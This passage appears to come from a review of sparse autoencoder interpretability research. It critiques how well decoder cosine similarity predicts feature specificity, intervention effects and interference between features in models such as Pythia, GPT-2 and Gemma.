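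In the poor SAE, 17 of the 22 matched features (77%) never fired when the true feature was present, so removing them could not change anything. The abstract presents the 77% as a share of the features that passed the 0.90 threshold, but according to the main text, only one of the 17 did.

The threshold is also easy to pass by chance in eight dimensions. With sign ignored, the best of 128 random directions typically reaches 0.83, and about 11% of features would have a random match of 0.90 or better. The audit reports the same recovery rate, 11%, for the poor SAE's settings. Most of those 17 failures therefore show only that a chance-level match may do nothing.

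A rerun with stricter numerical settings is more informative. The poor SAE now recovered 18 of the 22 features, far more than chance, and three of the 18 matches never fired. The good SAE recovered all 22, and two never fired. Among the recovered features that fired, the correlation between similarity and log specificity was 0.859 in the good SAE and 0.471 in the poor one. Similarity may therefore be a less reliable guide to specificity in poor SAEs, which most need checking, though each correlation rests on at most 20 features from one training run.

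All five silent matches have the same explanation. In the good SAE, for example, true features 1 and 8 pointed in almost exactly opposite directions, and the SAE represented both with a single direction. Because the matching ignored sign, that direction's overlap of −0.9997 with feature 8 counted as a match of 0.9997. SAE features can't have negative activations, so this one fired only for feature 1.

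Pushing the activations backwards along the same direction did produce feature 8, with a specificity of 310, so the direction was very good for controlling the feature even though it was useless for detecting it. Counting only positive overlaps would have excluded all five of these matches, but it would also have missed a direction that could control the feature.

The audit provides little evidence from a real language model. It estimated directions for 83 concepts in GPT-2 Small and lowered the threshold for a match to 0.5, but only seven concepts had a match. One of the seven matched features never fired. With so few cases, the true rate of matched features that never fire could be anywhere from under 1% to 58%. The median specificity was only 1.63, so removing a matched feature usually affected its own concept little more than the others.

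### When effects occur without a close match

In *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026) ran many more interventions in real models. In Pythia-160M, they looked for cases where a feature already in the residual stream and a feature in an MLP's output jointly predict a feature in the next layer's residual stream. They removed the MLP feature's contribution and called the effect strong if the later feature changed by at least two of its standard deviations.

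A high overlap was a good predictor of a strong effect. The effect was strong in 70% of cases where the MLP feature and the later feature overlapped by at least 0.7, compared with about 14% of the rest. But high overlaps were rare, so a search based on them would miss most of the strong effects. In 88% of 38,125 strong effects, the later feature overlapped with neither earlier feature by at least 0.7, and in 62% it overlapped with neither by at least 0.4. In Gemma 3 4B, where the test covered only the 30,000 most promising candidates, the figures were 54% and 19%.

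Those effects may still have occurred at overlaps well above chance, since an overlap of 0.3 in Pythia-160M's 768 dimensions is below both thresholds but far above chance. The 38,125 effects are also not all separate discoveries, because the same two features can appear in several cases with different third features. The measured outcome was a change in another SAE feature, not in the model's predictions. Some strong effects at low overlaps are expected, because decoder overlap does not account for the later feature's encoder vector.

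Whole dictionaries can also perform similarly without containing the same features. Ghosh and colleagues compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 or 50 million tokens with references trained on 500 million. They counted shared features by Paulo and Belrose's stricter rule, which uses both encoder and decoder matches. These are the results for Gemma 2 2B:

| Training tokens | Shared features, ReLU | Shared features, BatchTopK |
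|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 28.4% | 2.2% |
| 25 million | 41.1% | 16.9% |
| 50 million | 47.3% | 28.9% |

Reconstruction was close to the reference with 25 million tokens, and often with five million. Intervention results varied but did not steadily improve with more data. RAVEL tests whether an intervention changes one attribute while leaving others alone. One ReLU SAE scored 0.657 on it after five million tokens, compared with 0.641 for its reference. As with frozen decoders, a good score on such a test doesn't show that an SAE has found a particular set of directions.

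In the BatchTopK SAE trained on five million tokens, matched decoder directions had a mean overlap of 0.454 with the reference, while chance would give less than 0.1. This would count as strong agreement if the only test were whether the overlap beat chance, but barely one feature in 50 met the stricter standard.

In two of the paper's three example pairs, the matched features have the same index in both dictionaries, so some of the agreement may come from shared initialization. SAEs initialized independently would probably share even fewer features.

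### When unrelated features interfere

The main finding of *Signal in the Noise* is that an overlap between two features can affect what the model does even when the features don't share a meaning. Gong et al. define the interference between two features as their decoder overlap. Above-chance overlaps are common in the models they studied. In one layer of Pythia-70M, 14.5% of overlaps were above 0.1, compared with about 1.2% under the isotropic null.

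They sampled 180 target features from Pythia-70M and 480 from GPT-2 Small. For each target they chose other features with a range of overlaps but unrelated descriptions, changed the activations along those features' directions, and measured whether the next-token predictions moved towards tokens associated with the target. The shift was larger when the overlap was larger. This held under four increasingly strict definitions of "unrelated", and in regressions that controlled for the similarity of the descriptions and the type of layer. They also used random features as a baseline. The effect was much weaker in GPT-2 Small than in Pythia-70M.

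These controls make it unlikely that obvious similarities in meaning explain the result, but links that the descriptions miss could explain part of it. The researchers tried several intervention strengths on each sentence and kept the strongest shift, so the reported effects are best cases. Another type of intervention, which did not use decoder directions, had larger effects, but they hardly depended on overlap.

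The evidence that more overlap means more influence is weaker in the paper's test of transfer to larger models, which used text associated with the interfering features instead of changing activations. The main results cover 15 comparisons, with three kinds of target in each of five models. Text from high-overlap features beat the random baseline in 13 of them but beat text from lower-overlap features in only nine. In the three larger models, high-overlap text beat random text by about 2.5 percentage points on average, and the paper reports no clear transfer for several other kinds of target. The lower-overlap features had overlaps of at least 0.2, well above chance, so the comparison doesn't test the effect of chance-level overlaps.

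When two features' directions overlap, pushing the activation along one also moves it along the other, so some influence between them is unavoidable. The experiments on activations show that this movement can change the output, but the artificial pushes may be stronger than any that occur in ordinary text. The experiments also don't show whether the interference improves the model's predictions or makes them worse, as the harmful virtual weights do in the tiny transformer.

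One could measure the effect of overlap in normal operation by removing features at their natural strength and recording the change in the tokens associated with their neighbours. The comparison would need pairs of features with similar meanings, firing rates and coactivation but different overlaps, including some at chance level.
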